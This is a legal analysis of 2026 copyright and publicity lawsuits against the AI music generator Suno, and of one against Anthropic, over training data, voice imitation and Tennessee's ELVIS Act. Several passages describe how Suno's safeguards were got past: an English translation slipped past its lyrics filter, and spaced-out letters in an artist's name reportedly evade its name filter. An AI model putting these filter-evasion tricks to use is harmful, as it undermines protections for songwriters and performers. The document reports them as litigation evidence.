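Using many internet addresses may not count as circumvention. Suno could argue that it obtained the files the same way any other visitor would and only hid how often it visited. Getting past a CAPTCHA is a better basis for the claim, because a CAPTCHA blocks visitors until it is solved. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a federal trial court in Los Angeles thought Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA probably qualified as an access control. Gerencia would still need evidence that Suno got past a CAPTCHA to reach Gerencia's songs.

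The alleged copying from Genius matters to music publishers because it involves the text of lyrics, separately from any recording. Gerencia licenses its lyrics on the condition that websites display the title, songwriters and other identifying information. It says that Bright Data's browser omits the headers and footers where this information often appears, which it calls deliberate removal. Even if the removal was deliberate, Gerencia must also prove the knowledge about infringement that a claim over removed rights information requires.

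Gerencia divided its works into two lists. It had registered the works on the first list with the Copyright Office before the alleged infringement, so it can seek statutory damages for the copying of those works. It had not registered the works on the second list, but it relies on them for claims about circumvention and rights information, which courts have generally allowed without registration. A publisher with incomplete registrations can therefore use these claims to recover money for works that would otherwise add little to its case.

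#### The test with "15 Besos"

Gerencia's lawyers also tried to get Suno to reproduce "15 Besos", a song by Cornelio Vega y Su Dinastia. Suno rejected the original Spanish lyrics but accepted an English translation and generated a song in the same regional style, norteño, with a male singer. It titled the song "Quince Besos", which is the original title with the number spelled out.

The test is good evidence that Suno's lyrics filter is easy to avoid, but weak evidence that Suno copied the tune. The user supplied the translated words and asked for the style, and many norteño songs have male singers. To prove that Suno copied the music, Gerencia needs to show that the melodies match. The test would have been more useful if it had compared several generated versions with the original, as GEMA did in Munich.

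The complaint also cites Shulman's remark that Suno teaches its models to "continue a piece of music" as an admission. But predicting what comes next is an ordinary way to train a generative model, and it does not mean every finished song continues someone else's work.

#### Why California

Suno is based in Massachusetts, so Gerencia had to explain why a California court should hear the case. It cited the San Francisco office that Suno opened in March 2026 and Suno's use of Oracle servers, some of which Gerencia says are in San Jose. The office is weak evidence of a link between California and training that took place before it opened. The servers could matter more if Suno used the ones in California to store or process the songs.

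Gerencia later dropped Bright Data from the suit, as did Round Hill Music in its own case. Gerencia can still pursue Suno for the scraping, but it will have to treat Bright Data as a third party when seeking evidence. Gerencia had argued that the case should be heard in California partly because Bright Data, which it called Suno's agent, had links to the state. That argument depends on what Bright Data did for Suno, so it may still hold even though Bright Data is no longer a defendant.

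### Isbell's class action

On the day Gerencia sued in California, Isbell and three other musicians filed a proposed class action against Suno in federal court in Massachusetts. The others were David Lowery of the bands Camper Van Beethoven and Cracker, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. The case is before Judge Angel Kelley, not Judge Saylor, who has the labels' suits.

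Isbell, Lowery and colleagues (2026), in *Class Action Complaint*, allege that Suno built their identities into its models and lets users invoke them by name. They rely on publicity laws in several states and on Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act, which generally requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting data such as a voiceprint. The law allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The musicians will have to show that training a music model creates a voiceprint rather than a general ability to produce different kinds of singing.

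This approach matters because a label's licence may not cover the performer. Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026) points out that musicians often do not own their recordings but do own their publicity rights. If Isbell's theory succeeds, Suno could license every recording it uses and still need separate permission from the artists. This might benefit musicians such as Calle, who has played on more than 1,700 albums, mostly for other people.

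#### What the name tests show

The plaintiffs' lawyers typed musicians' names into Suno with no other instructions. "Ed Calle" produced Latin jazz, with a saxophone in the accompanying pictures. "Buddy Guy" produced Chicago blues with a male voice that, according to the complaint, has Guy's tone and phrasing. The lawyers say they have dozens of other examples.

Suno says its system converts an artist's name into a general description before making the song. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) reports the company's example, in which "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". If this is right, most of the test results are unsurprising. A list matching musicians to genres would be enough to put a saxophone in a song prompted with Calle's name, even if the music model had no information about him.

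The complaint's examples of evading the filter are harder to explain this way. Users can reportedly get past it by putting spaces between the letters of a name, as in "t a y l o r s w i f t". If the filter misses the name but the song still resembles the artist, some other part of Suno's system must have linked the name to the artist. That part could be a language model that contains information about famous singers, so the resemblance would not necessarily prove that Suno trained its music model on their names. Suno says it deliberately left artists' names out of its training labels.

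A fairer test would generate one set of songs from the artist's name and another from Suno's list of genres, then ask listeners to identify the singer without telling them which set each song came from. If they recognised Buddy Guy only in the first set, the musicians would have much better evidence that his name adds something to the songs that is specific to him.

#### Suno's motion and the amended complaint

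On 3 November, three days before the Presley and Eminem publishers sued, Suno asked Kelley to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment protects using a musician's name to describe a sound, and compared a prompt to a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". It also argued that federal copyright law preempts the claims, because Congress chose not to protect musical style and the states should not create "a shadow state law IP regime".

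The comparison with a producer is convincing for a user who wants to describe a style, but less so for a company that promotes its product with an artist's name. The complaint alleges that Suno has paid marketing partners who advertise its ability to respond to artists' names, and Klein notes that Suno withdrew an advertisement involving Mary J. Blige after learning that she had not authorised it. The musicians probably have a stronger claim over such advertising than over the existence of a model that has learned the sound of their music.

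Suno also objected that the four plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live, or on behalf of dead musicians. The artists and estates who joined the suit on 24 November help to answer this objection, because they include living musicians from ten more states and the heirs of Willie Colón and Sam Moore. Houghton reported that Kelley denied Suno's motion the next day in light of the new complaint. Such a denial is normal when a complaint changes, so it does not mean that she rejected Suno's arguments about free speech or preemption, which Suno can raise again.

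The new complaint also covers v6. It alleges that entering "Willie Colón" produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. The name in the lyrics shows that Suno did not always replace the prompt with general terms, but not that the singer sounded like Colón.

Isbell lives in Tennessee, and the original complaint invoked that state's publicity law. Kelley may therefore have to interpret the ELVIS Act before the California court does in the Presley case.

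### Presley's rights holders against Anthropic

Presley's rights holders sued Anthropic on 23 October, again with Busch as lead lawyer. They allege that Anthropic trained Claude on 274 of Presley's songs, including "All Shook Up" and "Can't Help Falling in Love", and that Claude produces unauthorised versions of them. They want $150,000 per song, or about $41 million in total, according to *Elvis Presley Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission* (Kreps, 2026), which included no response from Anthropic.

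The plaintiffs say they asked Claude to recreate particular songs "for a modern audience". Claude did so, and its output included a comment that the results kept the originals' structure and reused their hooks with light rewording. A chatbot's assessment of its own output is not reliable evidence of infringement, so a court would have to compare the lyrics themselves. Anthropic can argue that the user requested the resemblance by asking for new versions of existing songs. The plaintiffs can answer that Claude still had to supply the original material if the user did not paste it in.

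Busch previously represented Marvin Gaye's family in their suit over Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams' "Blurred Lines". The family won, and in 2018 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld most of the verdict. A dissenting judge objected that the decision let the family claim a musical style, which the majority denied. The case shows that a California jury can find infringement of a composition even when the defendants say they borrowed only its feel.

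## The Elvis suit of 6 November 2026

Presley's rights holders and their allies make five claims against Suno in a 51-page complaint. Two are Tennessee-law claims about Presley's identity, and three are federal copyright claims about songs, whether or not Presley sang them. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

The lead lawyer is Richard Busch, who also represents Gerencia 360 Music against Suno. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Elvis-Verwalter verklagen nun auch Suno*, reports that he is also behind the suits by Round Hill Music and Reservoir Media against both Suno and Anthropic. Busch can therefore test similar arguments in several cases, and a ruling in Round Hill's older case could change how he argues this one.

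### The plaintiffs

According to So, the group led by Elvis Presley Enterprises consists of organisations and individuals that own, or have exclusive authority over, Presley's name, image, likeness and copyrights. Schwarzkopp and The Express Tribune also list Authentic Brands Group, the parent of Elvis Presley Enterprises, as a plaintiff. This group brings the claims over Presley's identity. Elvis Presley Enterprises will have to show that it holds the right to his voice. That should be easy, because a Tennessee appeal court accepted in 1987 that the right had survived his death and that his estate could enforce it.

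Raleigh Music Publishing and its allied plaintiffs claim only songs. Their songs probably make up most of the 859 works, many of which are unrelated to Presley, although Raleigh may control some songs he recorded.

*Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Costa, 2026) names three of the songs in the copyright claim: "Can't Help Falling in Love", "Don't Be Cruel" and "All Shook Up". Otis Blackwell wrote the last two, although Presley shares the credit. Three other writers composed "Can't Help Falling in Love" in 1961 and based its tune on "Plaisir d'amour", a French song from 1784. Their copyright covers only what they added, so a Suno song that resembled only the old melody would not infringe it.

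Both groups must also prove that they own the right kind of interest in each song. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company can't sue for infringement if it holds only the right to sue. It must own, or have an exclusive licence to, one of the rights that copyright grants, such as the right to make copies. For songs published before 1964, the plaintiffs must also show that somebody renewed the copyright after 28 years, because renewal was not automatic. The owners of Presley's hits almost certainly renewed them on time, but some of the more obscure songs among the 859 works may not have been renewed.

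### The ELVIS Act claim

Elvis Presley Enterprises says Suno breaks Tennessee's ELVIS Act by letting users generate vocals that imitate Presley. According to Schwarzkopp, the plaintiffs argue that Suno exploits his identity whenever users name him while making a song. Costa reports that they rely on the part of the Act that extended liability to companies supplying the tools for such imitations. The Act also forbids making an unauthorised imitation of a voice available to the public, and this provision fits a song generator more easily than the one on tools.

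To win, Elvis Presley Enterprises has to prove that listeners can readily identify the generated voice as Presley's and that Suno knew nobody had authorised it. It also has to show either that Suno made the voice available to the public or that producing it is the "primary purpose or function" of Suno's service. It is unsettled whether a general music generator meets either test. Suno could argue that it didn't know a particular song would sound like Presley, though it could hardly deny knowing that it had no licence from his side.

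Presley's lawyers describe his "rich vocal timbre", his "warm velvety resonance" and a technique that shifted within a single song. Many baritones have a warm, rich tone, so these phrases will not identify Presley without evidence from people who have heard the generated songs. Because he sang in a range of styles, listeners have more ways to recognise him, but Suno also has more room to argue that a given vocal sounds like the gospel, country or blues singing that influenced him.

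A California court can apply the Tennessee Act because Presley lived in Tennessee. In *Cairns v. Franklin Mint* (2002), a case about souvenirs of Princess Diana, the same federal appeals court held that whether a dead person's right of publicity survives depends on the law of the place where they lived. Diana's estate lost because British law recognised no such right, but Tennessee law does. California has its own statute on dead performers, which since January 2025 has covered digital replicas in sound recordings and set minimum damages of $10,000. None of the five claims that So lists is under that statute.

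Federal law has no equivalent right. *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Vermeer, 2026) notes that Taylor Swift, the Backstreet Boys and Lionel Richie have tried to register trademarks on their voices, which experts expect to be difficult. No court appears to have interpreted the Tennessee law, although Vermeer describes it as "tested in court".

### The common-law publicity claim

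The second claim concerns much the same conduct but relies on Tennessee's judge-made right of publicity, which the 1987 appeal court recognised. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, a widely used summary of the common law, a person is liable for using someone's name, likeness "or other indicia of identity" without consent "for purposes of trade". Elvis Presley Enterprises would need to prove that a voice is one of these indicia under Tennessee law. It can cite *Midler v. Ford* (1988), in which the appeals court for California allowed Bette Midler to sue over an advertisement sung by an imitator, but that court applied California law.

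The *Restatement* says that "purposes of trade" ordinarily do not include entertainment. Suno can therefore argue that a generated song is entertainment, even if it sounds like Presley. The plaintiffs can answer that the imitation helps Suno sell subscriptions. Their argument would be much stronger with evidence that Suno or its marketing partners had advertised Presley's voice.

Presley's lawyers have practical reasons to add this claim, although it is disputed whether the common-law right still exists alongside the statute. Tennessee's statute has protected voices only since 1 July 2024, when Suno was already operating, so an older common-law right could cover earlier imitations. The common law also does not require proof of a tool's primary purpose.

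Punitive damages may be another reason. The ELVIS Act mostly limits a winner to its losses and the defendant's profits, but a successful common-law claim could add punitive damages. The plaintiffs allege that Suno acted "intentionally, maliciously and fraudulently", which closely follows Tennessee's test for these damages, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of that state of mind. Tennessee's legislature has generally capped punitive damages at twice the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater.

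### The copyright infringement claim

Both groups bring this claim, which covers all 859 works. They allege that Suno copied the works to train its models and that it now produces songs that copy them again.

According to Costa, the suit accuses Suno of training on Presley's recordings, which Sony owns. The publishers that own the songs can still object, because copying a recording also copies the composition in it. For the training claim, they need to show that at least one recording of each song was in Suno's training data. Sony and Universal have already found millions of their own recordings there, presumably including many of Presley's. If a confidentiality order prevents the labels from sharing that evidence, the publishers will have to obtain it themselves. If the recordings are in the training data, the dispute over training will be about fair use rather than whether Suno copied the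 songs.

For the generated songs, California's federal courts judge similarity in two stages. Experts first compare objective features such as melody, lyrics and rhythm, and the judge can end the claim if the songs share too little. Otherwise, a jury decides whether an ordinary listener would find the songs substantially similar.

The age of Presley's songs narrows the comparison. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the appeals court held that the copyright in a song registered under the old law, which applied until 1978, covers only what is in the copy deposited with the Copyright Office, usually sheet music. The Jordanaires' backing vocals on "Don't Be Cruel" would count only if somebody had written them into that copy, and Presley's phrasing would mostly not count. A generated song could therefore remind listeners of a Presley record and still have little in common with the composition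 the plaintiffs own. Much of what they say Suno took from Presley is covered, if at all, only by the two Tennessee claims.

### The circumvention claim

The plaintiffs also say that Suno bypassed technical measures protecting their works. This claim belongs to the owners of the songs, including Raleigh. It concerns how Suno obtained the music, so it does not depend on whether any generated song resembles theirs.

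The plaintiffs must prove that a particular measure controlled access to the works and that Suno bypassed it without authority. The obvious candidate is YouTube's rolling cipher, since Suno has admitted downloading training audio from YouTube.

Suno's admission does not establish where it got each of the 859 works. Suno trained on tens of millions of recordings and may have taken some from sites without comparable protection. The plaintiffs need download records, or at least file names that link particular songs to YouTube.

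Suno may also argue that the plaintiffs sued too late. The copyright statute generally gives an owner three years to sue, and Suno probably downloaded some music for its first models before November 2023. But the appeals court for California counts the three years from when the owner discovered the violation or reasonably should have. Suno told the labels about its YouTube downloads only in May 2025, so this defence looks weak against a claim based on those downloads.

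### The rights-information claim

In their last claim, the song owners allege that Suno removed or altered information identifying their works. That information could include a songwriter's name on a lyrics page or the title and owner stored with an audio file. Even if the plaintiffs prove that Suno removed it deliberately, they must also show that Suno knew or had reason to know that the removal would help someone infringe.

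That requirement defeated the photographers who sued in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), which binds the California court. CoreLogic's software stripped identifying data from photographs of houses that estate agents had uploaded, but the photographers had no evidence that the missing data would make infringement more likely or harder to detect. Presley's side and Raleigh would have a better argument if Suno removed the names of songs and owners to hide what it had copied, but they would need internal messages or instructions that showed this purpose.

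### The exhibits

The Presley side submitted nearly 50 recordings that it says infringe both his likeness and its copyrights. They include videos of Suno producing songs in a voice that sounds like Presley's, according to Vermeer. Its lawyers wrote that these "are NOT examples of Elvis Presley singing" and that there are "hundreds to thousands more" like them. They also called the voice "readily identifiable", a phrase from the ELVIS Act.

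So reports that the plaintiffs offer the recordings to contradict Suno's recent statements that it does not repeat melodies from other people's songs and does not allow prompts naming artists or copyrighted material. An exhibit could disprove one statement without affecting the other. A new tune in Presley's voice would not show that Suno copies melodies, and a copy of "All Shook Up" in an unfamiliar voice would not give Elvis Presley Enterprises a voice claim.

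Costa reports the plaintiffs' allegation that, in an October 2026 test, Suno produced a Presley-like vocal from lyrics that contained his name. Suno had released v6 by then, and Sony has not licensed Presley's recordings to the company. If the plaintiffs used v6 and the resemblance is close, Suno will have to explain how the model learned his voice. The model might have learned it from songs that users generated with older models, from uploaded audio or from other singers who imitate Presley. If the plaintiffs used an older model, the test is not evidence about v6.

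The Raleigh plaintiffs submitted three more generated songs, which they say infringe their own copyrighted works. Costa names songs in the copyright claim but does not say which song any of the exhibits resembles.

The 53 or so exhibits would cover only about 6 per cent of the 859 works, even if each copied a different composition. For the rest, the plaintiffs would have to rely on Suno's training copies or find more generated songs. Vermeer expects the case to centre on the exhibits, because a video of a machine singing in a dead man's voice is harder to dismiss than a theory about training data. That seems right for the voice claims. But most of the possible damages come from copyright in hundreds of songs, and the exhibits do little to prove that Suno copied any song they do not contain.

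### What the plaintiffs want the court to order

The plaintiffs want damages, and the copyright portion depends largely on the number of works. They also want the court to forbid further infringement, make Suno destroy unauthorised copies and require a full record of its training data.

#### An injunction

A plaintiff who proves infringement does not automatically get an injunction. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a judge considers whether the plaintiff has suffered harm that money can't repair, how an injunction would affect each side, and whether it would serve the public interest. Suno can argue that money is an adequate remedy for a business that already licenses songs for a fee. Elvis Presley Enterprises has a stronger answer to this argument for the voice than for the songs, because part of what it sells is control over where Presley's identity appears.

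An order to stop using 859 songs in future training would also be easier for Suno to follow than an order to stop producing Presley's voice. Suno could check its training files against a list of the songs, but it would have to recognise the voice in finished songs, including those whose users never typed his name. A filter strict enough to catch every imitation would probably block some singers who merely sound similar.

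#### Destroying the copies

Henderson reports that the plaintiffs want Suno to destroy unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. Deleting audio files and lyrics is fairly simple if Suno can find them all. But deleting a song from a dataset doesn't change the parameters of a model already trained on it, so the model can still reproduce whatever it could before.

Neither So nor Henderson mentions a request to destroy the models. The plaintiffs could argue that a model is one of the unauthorised copies if it has memorised their songs, as the Munich court found for six songs in *GEMA*. They might not need to win that argument, because Section 503 of the copyright statute also lets a court order the destruction of "articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced". Congress was thinking of things like printing plates and master tapes. A model that reliably produces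 a protected melody might qualify, but a judge could hesitate to treat it like a printing plate if nearly everything it produces is lawful.

If the court finds a violation on the circumvention or rights information claims, it can also order the "remedial modification or the destruction" of a product involved in that violation. That could let a judge require Suno to change a model instead of deleting it, if the plaintiffs can show that the model was involved in the violation and not just built afterwards.

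Removing a song from a trained model is difficult because the song is not stored in one place that engineers can erase. Suno could block outputs that match the plaintiffs' melodies, but the model would still retain whatever it has memorised. It could train the existing model further to make it less likely to reproduce certain songs, though a user might still find a prompt that reproduces one. Training a new model without the songs is the most reliable method and the most expensive. Even this might not remove Presley's voice if the new training data contained enough imitators.

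Regulators have forced companies to delete models before. In 2021 the photo storage company Everalbum agreed with the US Federal Trade Commission to delete facial recognition models built with its users' pictures. That was a settlement under consumer protection law, so its use as a precedent is limited. In its copyright settlement with authors, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated book files but kept its models.

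The plaintiffs would gain less from an order against Suno's older models because Suno is already retiring them as it moves to v6. An order covering v6 would hurt Suno much more, but the plaintiffs would first have to link v6 to the unlicensed copies. Any deletion might also have to wait, because the same files are evidence in the labels' suits and Suno has promised to preserve relevant data there. A judge would probably let Suno keep a restricted copy until those cases end.

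#### A record of the training data

The full training data record that the plaintiffs request would help them check whether Suno had destroyed everything it was supposed to. It could also show which of the 859 works Suno used, where it got them and which models it trained on them.

The plaintiffs will probably see much of this information before a final judgment, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant evidence from the other. But courts often restrict it to lawyers and experts. A record that the plaintiffs could use outside the case would be more valuable to a licensing business, since it would show what Suno had used without paying. Suno has closely guarded its training data in Massachusetts, so it will probably resist this part of the request as hard as the demand for money.

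## Whether the ELVIS Act reaches a music generator

No court has decided whether the ELVIS Act covers a company whose software can sing in almost any voice. Mehta wrote more broadly, in *Jason Isbell Sues Suno, Claiming AI Music Platform Exploits Musicians' Identities*, that courts have yet to settle whether state publicity laws apply to AI training and generated music. Any answer for Presley's voice is therefore an inference from the Act's wording and from rulings on other laws. The judge in California will have to predict how Tennessee's supreme court would read the Act. Tennessee's rules appear to let federal appeals courts, but not federal trial courts in other states, ask that court directly, so an authoritative answer may have to wait for an appeal.

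### Lehrman v. Lovo

The closest ruling concerns two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage. They allege that Lovo, which sells computer-generated narration, hired them anonymously through the freelance site Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. It paid them $1,200 and $400 and promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests. Lovo then sold clones of their voices to its subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors found out when they heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast.

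Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, dismissed most of the federal claims but let the actors sue under New York's publicity statute, which bars the use of a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. He read the statute as covering digital copies of living people, because it protects a person's identity and the word "voice" does not refer to any particular medium or device. Lovo had argued that the statute did not cover such copies, because the legislature had mentioned digital replicas only in a separate section about the dead. The legal scholar Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, called the opinion "a useful map" without endorsing every detail.

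Elvis Presley Enterprises has a more favorable statute than the actors who sued Lovo, because Tennessee's definition of voice expressly includes a simulation. But its facts are weaker. Lovo offered two particular people's voices as options and advertised its clones as practically indistinguishable from the originals. Suno does not appear to offer Presley as a named option, and it says it blocks prompts that name artists.

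Oetken also distinguished between copying a voice "whole cloth" and copying attributes such as tone or pitch. This distinction could hurt the Presley side, whose lawyers describe his voice largely through such attributes. They will need recordings in which the attributes together sound like one recognisable person.

### Making the voice available to the public

The plaintiffs' most promising claim is that Suno violated the ban on making an unauthorised voice available to the public, because they do not have to prove that Suno advertised with the voice or that imitating Presley is the main purpose of its service. Suno's computers produce the imitation and send it to whoever asked for it, which is arguably enough to violate the ban.

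Suno will probably argue that the user is responsible, having chosen the words and requested the song, but a user who types Presley's name supplies none of the sound. Oetken thought New York's statute could make Lovo's subscribers liable as well as Lovo. Tennessee's wording allows the same result, since a user who posts a fake Presley song also makes the voice available. Suno has a better argument if the user uploaded one of Presley's records and asked for a new version, because then the user supplied the voice.

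The word "public" is a bigger obstacle. Suno can argue that it delivers each song privately to one person, and that any publication happens later, when the user posts it. The plaintiffs' best reply is that the Act concerns the availability of the voice, not of any particular song. On that reading, if anyone with an account can get Presley's voice, Suno has made it available to the public, even though every user receives a different song. The plaintiffs could cite *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that a company had publicly performed television programmes even though it sent each subscriber a separate copy. Suno would answer that Aereo's subscribers were watching the same programmes. Songs that users share on Suno's own site avoid this difficulty.

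Suno's strongest argument comes from the structure of the Act. The legislature wrote a separate rule for companies that supply tools and limited it to tools whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's voice. That limit would achieve very little if every company whose software can imitate a singer on request also counted as making that singer's voice available to the public. A judge who wants each part of the Act to have some effect might conclude that Suno has to be judged under the rule for tools.

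The plaintiffs can answer that the two rules cover different businesses. Someone who sells a cloning program for customers to run on their own computers supplies a tool and never handles the resulting song, whereas Suno runs the model itself and delivers the finished audio. This seems to me the more natural reading of a rule that covers anyone who "transmits" a voice, but no court has considered either argument.

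### Suno as a tool

Lawyers who commented on the Act when it passed expected the tool provision to matter a great deal for AI companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) wrote that it "takes direct aim at AI platforms". Chambers' practitioner guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes it as reaching upstream to developers. According to the Korean news report *엘비스 측 “수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위”…가사에 이름만 넣어도 목소리 복제된다* (송, 2026), the firm Manatt thought liability could extend to companies that supply the underlying technology and to platforms that host the results.

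These predictions are convincing for an app that exists to clone one singer, but much less so for Suno, whose users generate about 7 million tracks a day. The plaintiffs allege hundreds to thousands of Presley imitations, and even 7,000 would be only 0.1% of one day's tracks. Suno told Costa that its product is for making original music, "not to trade on anyone's name or likeness". Given these numbers, a judge would probably accept that description of its main purpose.

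Because the provision covers any "algorithm", the plaintiffs could argue that the relevant tool is just the part of Suno's system that turns a singer's name into a matching sound, and that this part's primary function is to imitate particular people. This would be a serious argument if Suno's internal documents showed that the company had built such a component. It is much weaker if the ability to sound like Presley is a by-product of training on a great deal of music, because then no separate part of the system has that function.

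They could also argue that a tool qualifies if its main function is imitating identifiable singers, even if no single singer accounts for much of its use. Otherwise a service that cloned a thousand singers would escape liability because no one singer was its primary purpose, a result the legislature is unlikely to have wanted. But imitation would still have to be Suno's main function, and a request for a cheerful country song about a dog does not call for any particular singer's voice. Violating the Act is also a misdemeanour, and courts generally resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

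### Advertising and the sale of subscriptions

The remaining prohibition covers using a voice to advertise or solicit purchases. *All Shook Up* (Rodgers, 2025) describes two federal trial court decisions under the 1984 version of the law. In *Apple Corps v. A.D.P.R.* (1993), a music group broke the law by using the Beatles' likenesses to promote its shows. In *Gauck v. Karamian* (2011), a gossip website that wrote about a local news presenter did not break it, because she could not show that her name and image had increased the site's visitors or advertising revenue.

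The legislature loosened this rule slightly in 2024 by dropping a requirement that the defendant use the identity "as an item of commerce". Skadden's *Tennessee Law Addresses Proliferation of Deepfakes* (2024) describes the result as a ban on any unauthorised "commercial use". If that reading is right, Elvis Presley Enterprises could argue that Suno violates the ban by charging for a service that includes Presley's voice. But the phrase "commercial use" does not appear in this part of the Act, which still lists advertising, fundraising and the solicitation of purchases.

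Suno can cite *Gauck* and argue that there is no evidence anyone subscribed because of Presley. The plaintiffs might find such evidence in Suno's records, for instance if users who generated Presley songs on free accounts then paid to download more. An advertisement using Presley's name or voice, like those Isbell's group alleges for other musicians, would be far better evidence.

### What Suno has to know

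Suno had no licence from Presley's side, so the dispute over knowledge will be about whether it knew that its songs contained his voice. Read literally, the rule on making a voice available requires only knowledge that the use was unauthorised. But a company cannot easily know that a use is unauthorised without knowing that the use has happened, so a judge would probably require some proof of both. That could be hard to prove, because Suno generates 7 million tracks a day and its employees cannot listen to them all.

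Suno's name filter could help either side. If Presley is on the blocked list, Suno evidently foresaw that people would ask for him. But a company that tries to block such requests can more plausibly say it didn't know about the ones that got through. According to Costa, the plaintiffs call Suno's account of how it handles names "unequivocally false".

The plaintiffs tested Suno with lyrics that contained Presley's name. A filter that blocked the name in lyrics would also block lawful songs that mention him, as Marc Cohn's "Walking in Memphis" does, so Suno has a good reason not to use one. But it still needs to explain why a song about Presley should come back in a voice like his.

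The knowledge requirement becomes easier to meet after the complaint. Suno now has nearly 50 recordings that the plaintiffs say contain the voice, along with an explanation of how users obtained them. If the same requests still produced the same voice months later, Suno would find it much harder to claim it did not know. It could still argue that it knew only that its generator tended to produce the voice, not that each new song contained it. The Act does not state how specific the knowledge must be.

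### Federal preemption

In the Isbell case, Suno argues that federal copyright law displaces publicity claims over a musician's sound. The copyright statute displaces a state claim if the claim concerns the kind of material copyright covers and the right asserted is equivalent to one copyright grants, such as the right to copy or perform a work. Two appeals court decisions that bind the California judge, *Midler v. Ford* (1988) and *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), help show whether the statute might displace a claim over a simulated voice.

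Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a licence for the composition, and copyright law allowed it to make a sound-alike recording. The court still allowed Midler to sue, reasoning that copyright does not cover a voice because it is not a fixed work, and that she wanted to protect something more personal than a work of authorship. It limited its holding to the deliberate imitation of a widely known, distinctive singer to sell a product.

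Debra Laws sued over the use of her actual voice. Sony had licensed a few seconds of her 1981 recording "Very Special" from her record company and used them in a Jennifer Lopez song. The court held that federal law preempted her claim because she was really objecting to the use of a copyrighted recording. Her record company had the right to license the recording, and a state-law claim over her voice on it would have let her interfere with that right.

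A song in which Suno imitates Presley with entirely new sounds is closer to *Midler*, but if the song contains a piece of one of his records, it is closer to *Laws* and the complaint belongs to Sony. The voice claim is therefore safest when Suno has imitated Presley well without reproducing any recording, in which case the owner of the recording has no claim over the song. It is also safer if the plaintiffs focus on the songs Suno generates. When they write that Suno stole Presley's identity and keeps it "stored on servers", they come close to complaining that Suno copied his records for training, which *Laws* suggests only copyright covers.

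Suno's best argument against *Midler* is that Tennessee's law goes much further. Midler had a claim because Ford used the imitation to sell cars. Tennessee forbids publishing, performing, distributing or transmitting a person's voice without authorisation, even when nothing is being sold, and those acts closely resemble the ones covered by the exclusive rights in the copyright statute. Congress chose to let people imitate recordings, and Suno can argue that Tennessee has removed that freedom whenever the singer is recognisable.

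The plaintiffs can reply that the right differs from copyright because it depends on recognition. Anyone may borrow Presley's phrasing, rhythms and style as long as listeners do not mistake the singer for him. Oetken rejected Lovo's preemption argument in a footnote for a similar reason, that New York's statute protects identity and "not merely a property interest". But Tennessee's statute describes the right as property, which heirs can sell and record companies can enforce. That makes the right look less personal than the interest in *Midler* and more like a copyright in how someone sounds.

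I still expect the claim to survive for clear imitations that help Suno's business, because *Midler* binds the judge. The case for preemption is stronger for a song that a user makes for fun and never sells. It is stronger still if the court reads the Act as covering a singer's general style.

### Section 230

Suno might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post by barring courts from treating them as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another". Section 230 does not affect "any law pertaining to intellectual property", so Elvis Presley Enterprises could argue that the right of publicity is intellectual property and the protection does not apply.

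Appeals courts disagree about whether that works. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued web hosting and payment companies that served sites displaying stolen pictures. The appeals court for California held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property. It worried that services would otherwise have to follow the laws of 50 states, which would defeat the purpose of the protection. The publisher's publicity claim therefore failed where the protection applied.

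Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television presenter, sued Facebook after a photograph of her, taken without her knowledge by a shop's security camera, appeared in an advertisement for a dating service. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania ruled for her by two votes to one. It held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property also covers state law, including Pennsylvania's right of publicity. The judge in the Presley case has to follow *CCBill* instead, so the exception will not help the plaintiffs.

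Section 230 probably does not protect Suno from a claim under the ELVIS Act. It shields a service only from liability for someone else's information, and anyone who helps to create or develop information "in whole or in part" counts as a source of it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a site loses this protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The unlawful part of a fake Presley song would be the singing, which Suno's model generates after a user types in some lyrics and a name.

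Suno could reply that it offers a neutral tool and that users decide how to use it. That argument is more persuasive for a word processor, which adds no content of its own, than for a service that composes and performs the whole song. During the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry would be the software's own content and so fall outside Section 230's protection. His remark was not a ruling, and how Section 230 applies to generated music remains open. Suno has a stronger case when it only hosts a Presley imitation that a user made elsewhere and uploaded.

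### Conduct outside Tennessee

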